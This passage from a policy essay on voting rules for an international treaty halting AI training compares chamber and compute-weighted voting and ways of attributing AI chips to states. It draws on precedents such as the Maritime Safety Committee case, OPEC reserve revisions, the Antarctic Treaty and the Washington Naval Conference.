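The United States is now issuing its own rules for mining in international waters. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes a new way for American companies to obtain permits. A subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has applied under American law for many of the areas where sister companies hold exploration contracts with the Authority. The Council still extended one of those contracts, held by the company Nauru sponsors, by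 five years in July 2026. Chambers can protect a member from being outvoted, but they do little about a powerful state that stays outside. This weakness would be more serious for an AI halt without A.

The seabed rule also shows a risk in proposals that rely on an expert council. Suppose that an expert body recommends resuming training, and its recommendation stands unless a majority of each chamber rejects it. With A and B in one chamber and C, D and E in the other, A could secure the resumption alone, because B's vote would not be a majority of their chamber. Any two of C, D and E could also secure it, even if A and B both voted to reject. If the halt is supposed to be the default, the chambers should have to approve the experts' recommendation.

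### The five states in two chambers

The simplest version requires a majority of each chamber to lift the halt, which means both A and B and any two of C, D and E. This is the dual key plus a third key for the small states. The table compares this rule with the others using the Banzhaf index, which measures how often each state's vote decides the result.

| Rule for lifting the halt | A | B | C, D and E, each | Combinations that pass, out of 32 |
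|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of states, with half of the compute (Montreal, 1987) | 29.4 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 5 |
| Majority of each chamber (the London rule gives the same result) | 28.6 | 28.6 | 14.3 | 4 |
| 60 per cent of states and 60 per cent of compute (GEF) | 47.8 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Two-thirds of states, unless a majority of either chamber is opposed (Seabed Authority) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 6 |
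| Majority of each chamber, with votes inside it proportional to compute | 40 | 0 | 20 | 8 |

Under the GEF rule, A meets the compute requirement alone, so it needs only the votes of any two other states. B has no more influence than E. If A wants to resume training and B does not, any two of C, D and E can lift the halt by voting with A. If B wants to resume and A does not, B cannot lift the halt, whatever it offers the others. In the first case, this is better for the small states than separate majorities, under which B could keep the halt in place by itself. But a state in B's position could break the halt, and it would have little reason to sign a treaty that treated it like a state with a fifth of its compute.

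The GEF rule works better for its original purpose because no donor provides close to 75 per cent of the contributions. If A had 45 units and B had 41, each would have a veto on the compute count, and together they would need only one of the small states to pass a decision. A double count therefore protects the second-largest holder only if it has more than 40 per cent of the compute, alone or with allies.

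The last row follows some international commodity organisations, which put exporting and importing countries in separate chambers and weight votes by trade within each. The upper chamber here has only two members, and A holds 83 per cent of the votes, so B's vote never affects the result. Weighting votes inside a chamber is reasonable only if it has enough other members to outvote the largest one.

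The seabed rule gives all five states equal power. No state can block a decision by objecting alone, not even A, because blocking requires a majority against and one of two members is not a majority. If the rule instead required a majority in favour, A and B would each have a veto.

The Montreal rule counts only parties present and voting. If B abstained, A alone would be a majority of its chamber, so B could allow a resumption without endorsing it. Under the GEF rule, an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against. A government that privately accepts the evidence but fears criticism at home might therefore prefer the Montreal rule.

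### Disputes over who belongs in which chamber

China joined the Montreal Protocol as a developing country, a status it qualified for because Article 5 counts consumption per person. It has stayed in that group, although it later became the world's largest producer and consumer of the controlled chemicals. South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are also in the group today. In 2022 the US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment, which extends the Protocol to another family of chemicals, and added a declaration that China was not a developing country.

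China gains little voting power from this status, since it has one vote among well over a hundred in its group. It does gain access to the Fund and more time to make its cuts. If a halt treaty paid states without compute or gave them easier access to models, it would create similar disputes, and states might choose a chamber for its benefits rather than its votes.

In a small agreement, the rule for assigning states to chambers would also affect who has a veto. Suppose the treaty divides states by compute per person, as Article 5 does with chemicals, and that B has a billion people and C has ten million. C has 4 units of compute to B's 15, but almost 27 times as much per person. C would therefore join A in the upper chamber, and B would move down to sit with D and E. C would then have a veto, while D and E could outvote B. Dividing states by total compute would keep B in the upper chamber,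 which better fits its ability to break the halt.

A total-compute criterion can also cause trouble as states grow. If C bought enough chips to qualify as a third member of the upper chamber, any two of A, B and C could form a majority there, so A and B would each lose their veto. D and E, left alone in the lower chamber, would each gain one. B, C, D and E could then lift the halt against A's wishes. A and B would therefore resist C's promotion even if C met the treaty's criteria. Drafters could require every original member of the upper chamber to agree, which would keep A's and B's vetoes but make the chamber a list of named states again.

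### Blocking and buying votes

Separate majorities differ from a plain dual key only in that they can block a resumption that both A and B want. Whether this is worth the added risk of deadlock depends on how likely A and B are to agree to a resumption that harms the other states.

That is also when A and B would have a reason to buy votes in the smaller chamber. If either opposes a resumption, it can block it in the upper chamber without buying votes. If both want to resume, they need the votes of any two of C, D and E. The first two to accept get the chips or aid and the third gets nothing, so each has a reason to settle for little. The protection is therefore weakest when A and B both want to resume, which is the one case it exists for. Under the GEF rule, A and B could end up bidding against each other, which would at least raise their offers.

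The worry has a precedent in the International Whaling Commission, whose members agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling. Lifting the ban takes three-quarters of the votes. Japan gave aid to several small states that joined the commission and voted with it. Critics called this vote-buying, which Japan denied. In 2006 Japan's side won a symbolic resolution against the ban by one vote, but it never came close to three-quarters, so the ban stayed in place. Japan left the commission in 2019.

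Outside interests can shape a state's vote without bribery. PINA reported that after the Seabed Authority extended the contract of the company Nauru sponsors, Nauru's government said its priority was to protect its role as a sponsoring state. Nauru has an ordinary economic interest in mining, and it would be unfair to say its position was bought. A small state that hosted an American data centre might likewise support lifting an AI halt early because it depended on the rent, and no rule against bribery would apply.

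Making the lower chamber larger would help a little. With 48 members, as in the earlier example of a halt with 50 parties, A and B would need 25 supporters, and that many deals would be hard to keep secret. A fund modelled on the Montreal Protocol's would probably help more. If a committee with equal seats for both chambers paid every state without compute according to published criteria, A and B could cut off a state that voted against them only if four of the committee's seven members from the lower chamber agreed.

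## Whose compute counts as a state's own

Separating states with compute from states without it, like weighting their votes, requires a count of each state's chips. But private companies own most AI chips, and they often install them in one foreign country and rent them to customers from another. Drafters have four main options for the attribution rule:

- **Location:** the state where the chip stands.
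- **Ownership:** the state where the owner is based, or where its parent company is. These can differ, because a cloud company may hold a foreign data centre through a local subsidiary.
- **Control:** the state that can switch the chip off or deny others access to it, either directly or by giving orders to a company.
- **Use:** the state whose companies or researchers run their work on the chip.

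Researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities use a similar scheme in a paper on "compute sovereignty". They ask how much AI compute is located in a country, what nationality its owners are, and what nationality the chip suppliers are. Counting by supplier would assign nearly every advanced chip outside China to the United States, so it would be of little use for allocating votes.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

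The newest figures by location come from customs records. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power, estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 was in the United States. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share at about 10 per cent, including chips that China makes itself.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier count of individual sites, put the American share at about 75 per cent and the Chinese share at about 15 per cent in March 2025. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *GPU Clusters* that the count covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. In the same data, China's share was about 40 per cent at the start of 2022, and the researchers could not tell whether that was real or a result of missing data. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. If votes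 had followed this dataset, China would have lost more than half of its share of the vote in three years, possibly because of gaps in the data.

Counting compute by owner gives China a smaller share. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google owned a quarter of the world's AI compute, about 5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a total of about 20 million.

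The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise the Chinese share to between 8 and 10 per cent, and adding the top of the range would raise it to about 13 per cent. The owner figures also exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

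Data on who uses compute are the thinnest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers only five developers, all American-owned. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic about 1.19 million, although each owned very little of that. Google DeepMind used about 1.58 million, but the true figure could be from 1 to 2.5 million. If a use rule went by a developer's head office, DeepMind's chips would count for the United Kingdom, which would then have about 8 per cent of the world's AI compute, more than Chinese companies have bought legally.

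Nobody outside government can properly count military clusters. Epoch AI's estimates rely on company accounts, analysts and press reports, and a defence ministry could keep a cluster out of all these sources.

The choice of rule makes little difference to the American lead, since the United States has most of the compute whether one counts by location or by owner. It matters much more to China and to countries that host foreign-owned chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports, from the Oxford research, that 33 countries have AI data centres. Under a location rule, most states would have only whatever basic votes the treaty gave them.

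### A data centre in the Emirates

Suppose that an American cloud company owns 100,000 H100-equivalents in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It rents 40,000 of them to a French developer and uses the rest for its own products. If each state receives one vote for every 1,000 H100-equivalents, the site is worth 100 votes:

| Attribution rule | UAE | United States | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 100 | 0 | 0 |
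| Ownership (parent company) | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Control | Disputed | Disputed | 0 |
| Use | 0 | 60 | 40 |

Under the ownership rule, all 100 votes go to the UAE instead if the treaty defines ownership by the immediate owner and the American company holds the site through an Emirati subsidiary.

The control rule doesn't clearly settle which state the compute belongs to. The American company could shut the site down remotely or cut off the French developer, and its government could order it to. But the UAE could cut the electricity or send in the police. Both states therefore have control if that means being able to stop the chips, but the United States has the better claim if it means being able to use them for a forbidden training job, because the UAE would probably need the company's software and engineers.

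A single site of this size is only half a per cent of the world total, but such sites add up. Suppose that A's companies keep 10 of their 75 units abroad, 5 in D and 5 in E, and that lifting the halt takes 85 per cent of the votes:

| Attribution rule | A | B | C | D | E | Smallest groups that can lift the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 75 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 3 | A and B; or A, C, D and E |
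| Location | 65 | 15 | 4 | 8 | 8 | A, B and either D or E; or A, C, D and E |

If compute counts toward the state where it is located, A and B can no longer lift the halt by themselves. The Banzhaf shares of D and E rise from 5.3 to 15.8 per cent, although neither has bought any chips.

Host countries could gain much more than this from projects like the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power at the end of 2025, when its chips ran on 1.9 gigawatts, the campus would support about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, more than a fifth of the world's total at the time. Other countries will have added chips by the time such a campus is finished, but a location rule could still make the UAE one of the largest holders of votes while foreigners owned most of the chips.

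### The ships of Liberia and Panama

The closest precedent concerns merchant ships. The 1948 convention of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), now the International Maritime Organization, required all 14 members of its Maritime Safety Committee to have "an important interest in maritime safety" and at least eight to be "the largest ship-owning nations".

The organisation's Assembly met in January 1959 to elect the first committee. It had a list of members ranked by registered tonnage, taken from Lloyd's Register of Shipping, with Liberia third and Panama eighth. Foreigners owned most Liberian and Panamanian ships and had registered them there for low taxes and light regulation, a practice known as using a flag of convenience. The Assembly voted on the countries in list order. It rejected Liberia by 14 votes to 11 and Panama by 14 to 9, and gave their places to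 the countries ranked ninth and tenth.

The British delegate had argued that ships "had really to belong" to the country concerned, and that neither state could contribute much on safety. The American delegate replied that nobody could sensibly leave out two countries with 15 per cent of the world's active fleet. After the vote, the Assembly agreed to a Liberian proposal to ask the International Court of Justice whether the vote had followed the convention.

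Norway suggested a formula to the Court that would start with the tonnage under a country's flag, subtract foreign-owned ships, and add ships that its nationals had registered elsewhere. The British and Dutch governments opposed using a formula. They argued that "ship-owning nations" had no precise meaning and that the Assembly could judge for itself which states qualified.

In *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960), the International Court of Justice found by nine votes to five that the Assembly had broken the organization's convention.

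The judges first considered whether the Assembly had any choice. Under the convention, eight members "shall be" the largest ship-owning nations, and the judges read this as an order. They held that being one of the eight largest was itself an important interest in maritime safety, so the Assembly could not test that interest separately. The word "elected" did not change this, because it had replaced "selected" in the last days of drafting without any discussion. The drafting history also showed a consistent aim, since every draft kept the large fleets in the majority despite India's effort to reduce their influence.

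The judges then had to decide how to measure a fleet, and chose registered tonnage alone. The convention had come into force once enough states with a million tons each had joined, and nobody had asked who owned those ships. The Assembly had used registered tonnage to choose Japan and Italy for the organisation's Council and to divide up its costs. Earlier treaties on safety at sea had also treated a ship as belonging to the state that registered it. The judges said the nationality of shareholders would be "difficult to catalogue, to ascertain and to measure".

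The opinion also gives the practical reason that the committee could only make recommendations, which would achieve little without the states that had legal authority over much of the world's shipping. Some governments had argued that a flag should count only if there was a "genuine link" between the ship and the country. The judges considered this argument irrelevant because registration settled the matter.

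Two of the five dissenting judges gave reasons. Klaestad (1960), in *Dissenting Opinion of President Klaestad*, argued that a state had to meet both conditions and that an election implies a choice, so the Assembly could decide that Liberia and Panama lacked an important interest in safety. He therefore saw no need to decide what "ship-owning" meant. He also made a strong textual argument that the majority's reading gave the safety condition no effect.

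*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Moreno Quintana* (1960) argues that registering a ship is an administrative act, while owning a merchant fleet is an economic reality that depends on a genuine link between the owner and the flag. It holds that a flag should reflect a country's own economy, "not the interests of third parties or companies". A French or Chinese negotiator could make almost the same argument against counting American chips in Abu Dhabi as Emirati.

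Drafters of a halt could avoid Klaestad's objection by stating whether the measure is binding. Moreno Quintana's objection is harder to answer, because it concerns the measure itself. IMCO's Assembly decided in September 1965 to amend the clause, enlarging the committee and changing how it was elected. The *Amendment to the Convention on the Intergovernmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1965) took effect in 1968.

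The later history of shipping also shows how a register can go wrong. *From Flags of Convenience to Flags of Deceit* describes states that welcome badly maintained ships, or ships engaged in illegal activity, and are unwilling to control them. If a halt treaty let companies choose where to register their chips, some states would compete to offer the easiest registration and gain votes as a result. A chip register should therefore record each chip's physical location rather than a state its owner chooses.

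### What a count of chips would need

IMCO could rely on Lloyd's Register, a record of individual ships that all sides accepted as accurate. AI chips have no equivalent, so a halt treaty would have to create one, listing each chip's serial number, type, location and owner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that members locate existing chips and track new ones to enforce the halt, so a vote count could use the same records.

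New chips would be fairly easy to register because few factories make them, but chips already in use would be harder. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. It estimates smuggling both by tracing how chips leave legal supply chains and by studying sales inside China, and reports that the two ranges overlap substantially. Inspectors could use the same cross-check to estimate a total, but it wouldn't identify individual machines.

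If a government's companies held smuggled chips, declaring the chips would bring the government votes but might expose the suppliers to prosecution, so the treaty would probably need an amnesty. A government that wanted a secret cluster for forbidden training would not declare it and would accept having fewer votes.

The treaty would also have to specify when a chip starts to count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mostly counts chips when the maker records the sale, and it leaves out unsold stock. At the time of sale, chips may still be with a company that assembles servers, and installing them can take weeks or months more. The treaty could instead count chips toward votes once inspectors confirm they are installed, which would be slower but harder to dispute.

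Idle chips are harder to handle. Counting them would give votes to a state that keeps unused hardware in a warehouse. But a halt would itself idle some chips that companies had bought for training runs the treaty now forbids, and ignoring those chips would take votes from states for obeying. Counting every installed chip, running or not, would avoid this penalty, and inspectors would not need to monitor chip activity for the vote.

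Old chips may not need a special rule. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, already counts as only about a third of an H100, so a further reduction for age would penalise it twice. The register would still need to remove scrapped chips, with proof that their owners had destroyed them.

The number of votes a chip earns depends on how its speed is measured. Epoch AI converts chips to H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips equals about 2.3 H100s. Under an 8-bit count, a chip that doubles its speed on 8-bit numbers gets twice as many votes as one that doesn't, even if the two are equally fast on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI notes that its ownership data exclude the chips Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. The rated speed of Huawei's chips may not match their performance in practice, so China would be happy with a count based on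 rated speed, while the United States might prefer tests on real training work.

Taiwan would be hard to classify even in the statistics. According to World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain*, a widely used trade database has no entry for Taiwan and includes it in a group called "Other Asia". A location rule would have to say whether chips in Taiwan counted for China, for Taiwan or for nobody. Counting them for China would give Beijing votes for chips it cannot access, and in the five-state example one extra unit is enough to give B a veto when the required majority is 85 per cent. Counting them for Taiwan might keep China out of the treaty. The World Trade Organization admitted Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", which avoids calling it a state, and a halt treaty could register its chips under a similar name. The least contentious option would be to follow the IAEA's practice and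 inspect those chips without giving anyone votes for them.

### The rule that is hardest to manipulate

Counting compute by who uses it would be the easiest rule to manipulate. A company can start or end a rental in minutes, so a government could pay a friendly company to rent chips on the day of the count. Use is also hard to verify, because cloud companies keep their customers' work confidential. Epoch AI's estimates can be off by hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents even for the largest developers, whose contracts attract close attention.

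Ownership is more stable, but legal restructuring can change it without moving any machines. Outside investors already share ownership of some of xAI's data centres through separate companies, and Meta's planned Hyperion site will have a similar structure. Epoch AI therefore assigns owners without strict legal criteria. That is reasonable for research, but a government about to lose a vote would challenge these judgements. Counting compute under the parent company's home country would prevent some manipulation, but a parent company can also move its headquarters.

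Control is the most relevant test for a halt, because a state that cannot run the chips cannot use them to break the agreement, but it is hard to prove. Inspectors could ask a government to switch off a data centre and check that it did, but this would not show whether anyone else could switch it back on. Companies also sell packages that promise more national control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys those of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and concludes that they often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. Under a control rule, governments could buy such a package to gain votes while the supplier quietly kept the ability to cut them off.

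Location is the hardest criterion to manipulate, because changing the count means physically moving or building something, which takes months. Inspectors can also visit large data centres and compare serial numbers with the register. Outsiders can sometimes estimate a site's size without the owner's help, as Epoch AI did for Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Counting by location also fits the Court's practical argument, since Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins expect states that host AI compute to be better placed to impose their rules on it.

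Counting chips by location has the weakness Moreno Quintana saw in registration, because it gives host states votes for chips that belong to others. Drafters could reduce this weakness by counting a chip only if it is in the state where its owner's parent company is based. The 100,000 chips in the Emirates would then give no one votes. A state could not gain votes just by hosting chips or just through a change of paperwork.

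But that rule would also change who has power. In the example with 10 of A's units abroad, excluding them reduces the total to 90. A then has 72 per cent of the votes and B almost 17 per cent, so B gains a veto, and A and B together can lift the halt without C, D or E. A would have strengthened its rival by building data centres abroad, so it would probably insist on counting them.

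## Acquiring chips in order to gain votes

Whichever attribution rule a treaty adopts, a state can raise its count by getting more chips. An obvious objection to compute-weighted voting is that governments will buy chips to gain votes, so an agreement meant to slow a race will give its members a new reason to stockpile chips they could use to race.

### What one more unit buys

In the five-state example, with votes proportional to compute and 85 per cent required, B gains a veto by adding one unit of compute to its 15. Its share of votes rises only to 15.8 per cent, but its share of power on the Banzhaf index rises from about 37 to 50 per cent.

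A can undo this by buying nearly six units, which would bring the total to 106.7 and dilute B's share back to 15 per cent. For every further unit B adds, A would have to buy another 5.7. After one such exchange, the states have the same power as before and together own almost 7 per cent more compute.

Most purchases would not increase the buyer's voting power, though. C could go from 4 units to 9 without gaining any power. If C acquired a tenth unit, A and B could no longer lift the halt by themselves, but D and E would gain exactly as much as C without paying anything. If a simple majority were enough to lift the halt, B would have to buy 50 units to stop A from deciding alone. The incentive to buy chips is strong mainly for a state just short of a veto.

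Suppose that China held 10 per cent of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly the stock at the end of 2025. To pass 15 per cent, it would need about 1.2 million more, which would cost some $36 billion at the price of about $31,000 per H100 that Scher and colleagues use. Each further 100,000 chips would cost China about $3 billion, and the United States would have to spend nearly $18 billion to keep China's share from rising. Both governments could afford this, and they could earn much of the money back by using the chips to run existing models. But at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, China's extra 1.2 million chips could also complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in two and a half days, so a race for votes would shorten the time a state needed to break the halt.

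The rule would also affect trade. If A sold B one unit instead of using it at home, B would have 16 of the 100 units, enough for a veto. A would therefore have a new reason to restrict chip exports, and B would have a new reason to suspect that export controls were really about votes.

### Oil reserves in the 1980s

Governments have seldom received votes for hardware, but several agreements have based an entitlement on a quantity that members could change. The best-known case is OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, which set production quotas for its members in 1982. During the 1980s, several members announced that they had far more oil than previously reported. The figures in the table are American government data cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *Does OPEC really have 80 percent of the world's oil?*

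| Country | Reserves before (billion barrels) | Reserves a year later | Year of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 66.7 | 92.7 | 1985 |
| Iran | 48.8 | 92.9 | 1988 |
| Iraq | 47.1 | 100.0 | 1988 |
| United Arab Emirates | 33.1 | 98.1 | 1988 |
| Venezuela | 25.0 | 56.3 | 1988 |
| Saudi Arabia | 172.6 | 257.6 | 1990 |

Together the six countries added about 304 billion barrels, or 77 per cent. Other sources differ on the details. Oil & Gas Journal's *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* dates the Emirati increase to 1986 and the Saudi one to 1988, and puts Iraq's increase at 28 billion barrels instead of 53 billion. It mentions the usual explanation, that quotas depended partly on reserves and members wanted larger quotas.

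Two facts support that explanation. The increases came without significant new discoveries and while oil prices were falling, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991*. The countries also seem to have set their figures in response to one another. *Further Reflections on Middle East Reserves*, from the Association for the Study of Peak Oil (ASPO), reports that after Kuwait announced 92 billion barrels in 1987, Abu Dhabi announced 92, Iran 93 and Iraq 100. ASPO argued that world oil production would soon decline, so it had an interest in doubting large reserves, but geology is unlikely to produce such a sequence.

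There are other explanations for the increases in reported reserves. Western companies had run these oil fields until governments nationalised them, mostly in the 1970s, and many analysts think the companies' estimates had been too low. Governments also like to appear rich in oil when they borrow or negotiate. The link between reserves and quotas was also loose. Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's challenge* notes that OPEC suspended its quotas in 1986, although it soon agreed on new ones, and that its thorough revision in September 1993 matched quotas to members' current production capacity. Iran, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela received substantial quota increases, but Iraq, Kuwait and the UAE did not, although all six had raised their reported reserves.

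OPEC members seem to have kept raising their reserve estimates anyway. In 2010 Iraq, which then had no quota but expected to negotiate one, raised its estimate from 115 to 143 billion barrels. Within days Iran raised its own from 138 to 150 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's reserves reflect politics*.

OPEC members could raise their reported reserves without finding any more oil because outsiders could not check the figures. A state that claimed chips it did not have would be easier to catch, because inspectors can visit a data centre and count the chips. OPEC's experience is therefore a good argument for verification, but it is weak evidence about whether states would buy real chips to gain votes.

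### Refrigerants and the years that counted

The Kigali Amendment is a better test because it rewarded real output. In this 2016 addition to the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to cut their use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that strongly warm the climate. Each country's cuts start from a baseline. For most rich countries, the baseline used average HFC output and consumption from 2011 to 2013, which had already passed. For China and most other developing countries, it used 2020 to 2022. Both formulas also add an allowance for an older family of refrigerants.

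Chinese manufacturers thus knew more than three years ahead when the count would start. They expected Beijing to divide the national quota among companies according to their output in those years. The Chinese trade press described factories that expanded and sold HFCs at or below cost to keep their volumes up. Prices rose sharply once the quotas took effect in 2024.

China's baseline was generous. The country could legally raise its HFC consumption by up to 15 per cent, according to *China's HFC emissions exceed 20 per cent of global total*, published by VASA, an Australian trade body for vehicle air conditioning. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, makes the same complaint in *China's emissions of climate harming refrigerants*. China had to limit its use to the baseline in 2024 and does not have to cut it by 10 per cent until 2029.

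The scramble for quota does not explain all of this. Chinese emissions of the three main HFCs had grown about thirtyfold since 2005, and that growth began long before anyone had agreed on a baseline, as people bought air conditioners and factories replaced the older refrigerants. The allowance for those older refrigerants would have left room for growth even if no company had raised its output to gain quota.

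The Chinese government also acted against the scramble. On 28 December 2021 it announced a freeze on new production capacity for five of the most common HFCs, two years before the amendment required it to limit production (Oxford Institute for Energy Studies). Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants* calls this a significant step by the world's largest producer. But the freeze began only in the last of the three baseline years and exempted projects that already had approved environmental assessments (IGSD, *China Issues Policy to Control New Production Capacity for Selected HFCs*).

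The refrigerant companies had a direct reason to produce more, because each expected a share of the quota. Under compute-weighted voting, governments would get the votes, and a cloud company would gain nothing from its country's extra vote. A government that wanted more votes would have to pay or order companies to buy chips they did not otherwise want. The danger is therefore smaller than the refrigerant case suggests, except where the state already directs such purchases.

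### Research stations in Antarctica

Antarctica is the one case in which governments themselves built something and received a vote in return. The twelve countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 have permanent votes. Any other party has a vote while it is "conducting substantial research activity there". The treaty gives a research station or an expedition as examples. Decisions need consensus, so any country with a vote can block them. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* lists 57 parties, of which 29 have a vote.

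Poland became the first newcomer to gain a vote under the Antarctic Treaty, in 1977, after it had built a station. Nearly every later applicant also built one first, according to *Demonstration of “substantial research activity” to acquire consultative status* (2016). The study compared the number of beds at each country's stations with the number of scientific papers on Antarctica its researchers published from 2011 to 2015. Output ranged from 0.29 to 41.3 papers per bed, and among the smaller programmes there was no obvious relationship between beds and papers. Canada, Denmark and Switzerland had no stations, but their output was comparable to that of some countries with votes.

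States had therefore built what other members could easily see, and much of it did little for science. Many stations stand on the scarce ice-free coast, where seals and penguins breed, so building them also harmed the environment that treaty members had promised to protect.

Applicants also had motives other than votes. Better Start Approach's *The formation of an Antarctic Treaty* notes that interest in the treaty grew quickly in the 1980s, when fishing and mining in the region began to look possible. A station also supports a future territorial claim, and Argentina and Chile have established small civilian communities. Still, an applicant could have pursued most of those interests without building a station at the moment it wanted a vote. Nearly all applicants followed the same sequence, which suggests that the vote affected at least the timing and form of the investment.

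Only 17 countries, however, have gained a vote this way in more than sixty years, although the reward was a veto over a whole continent. Pannatier observed in 1994 that the treaty does not say who decides whether a state's interest is substantial, or by what criteria. In practice, existing members decide by consensus, and they can put politics ahead of the research. Disagreements over the war in Ukraine have held up applications from both Belarus and Canada, according to Diplomatic Courier. A state is less likely to invest in a vote if its rivals can refuse to grant it. An automatic count of chips would remove that uncertainty, which would make the process fairer but also make buying chips a safer way to gain votes.

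The treaty also has no formal way to take a vote away. Decisions need consensus, so a country whose research had dwindled would have to agree to lose its own vote. A halt treaty would need to require regular chip counts, because otherwise a state could buy chips to gain votes, then sell the chips and keep the votes.

### The battleship *Mutsu*

The Washington Naval Conference of 1921 and 1922 shows how states behave when negotiators are about to count what they already have. Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, proposed that the naval powers stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and fix the sizes of their fleets in proportion to existing strength. Unfinished ships counted toward that strength, with a half-built ship counting as half (Australian Press Association).

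On this basis, Hughes calculated that Japan should have slightly more than half of the American tonnage, and he offered six-tenths as a concession. Japan wanted seven-tenths. Hughes told his ambassador in Tokyo that a ratio based on "general assumptions of national needs" would mean going back to competitive building, according to the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan*. The choice of date mattered far more than the choice of measure. According to *The Icarus Factor*, a history of the conference, the ratio in 1928 would have been about 10 for the United States, 11 for Britain and 9 for Japan if all three countries had finished their building programmes.

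The hardest dispute was over Japan's new battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes treated as unfinished and included in his list of ships to scrap. The Japanese navy had commissioned it on 24 October, less than three weeks before the conference opened. Tokyo refused to give up the ship, which schoolchildren had helped pay for. The delegates reached deadlock on 30 November.

The solution kept the ratio and enlarged the fleets. Japan kept *Mutsu*. The United States completed two more battleships and scrapped two old ones, which raised its tonnage from 500,650 to 525,950 without adding ships. Britain was allowed to build two new battleships and agreed to scrap four older ships once the new ones were ready. Press Association's *Smaller Navies* (1921) gives these figures from the official statement. The British government later told Parliament that it had "no alternative" if the ratios were to survive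 (Hansard (1922)). Keeping one disputed ship led to four others, much as B's one unit would lead to almost six for A.

Navy General Board, a naval history site, gives a British example closer to the stockpiling argument. A few weeks before the conference, Britain formally ordered four huge warships that its Treasury did not intend to pay for. At the conference, British negotiators could offer to cancel them, and all four counted toward the tonnage Britain gave up. Governments that expect their ships to be counted may thus inflate their position with paper orders, which cost much less than ships.

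But the naval race itself had little to do with the conference. The American programme dated from 1916, and the three powers were building ships because they feared one another. The conference succeeded largely because it stopped them when none wanted to pay for more ships.

The competition then moved to cruisers, which the treaty left uncapped, and Japan and Britain soon began large programmes to build them. A trade journal of the time, preserved by Maritime History of the Great Lakes, warned that if the next conference again used "existing strength", Japan would be entitled to a much larger ratio in the smaller ships. States that have seen one count based on existing strength can prepare for the next. If a halt treaty counted AI accelerators but not, say, ordinary processors or half-finished chips, governments might collect the uncounted kinds instead.

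### Buying ahead of export controls

Chinese companies have already stockpiled chips in response to government rules, though not to gain votes. In 2024 they bought large amounts of high-bandwidth memory before American controls on it took effect in December. In early 2025 they rushed to buy the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. They reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of the year. Washington began to require licences for H20 exports in April. Nvidia told investors that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in that quarter and had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion.

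$16 billion would buy some 1.3 million H20s at about $12,000 each. An H20 performs about 15 per cent as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the orders would have amounted to about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 per cent of the world's stock at the end of that year. That is about the size of the single unit that gives B a veto. Chinese buyers placed the orders within three months because they expected a rule to change, which shows that a state close to a veto could gain one quickly if suppliers were willing to sell.

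Smuggling shows that some buyers will also pay extra and break the law to get chips. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was more than three times the size of the H20 orders. These buyers wanted to train and run models and expected chips to become scarcer, which was reason enough to buy without the prospect of votes.

Beijing has not always put total compute first. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them, partly because they wanted customers for Chinese-made chips. In January 2026, after Washington had also agreed to sales of the more powerful H200, Chinese customs officers reportedly told agents that the chip could not enter the country. Under compute-weighted voting, each refusal would have left Beijing with fewer votes, and it might have decided differently.

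### How much votes would add

Weighting votes by compute would probably add little to total demand for chips at first. The American companies that own most of the world's AI compute bought it to make money, and a few extra votes for the United States would not change their plans. When chip factories already sell everything they make, a government that buys chips for votes mostly takes them from other buyers and raises the price. Over several years, higher prices would encourage companies to build more factories.

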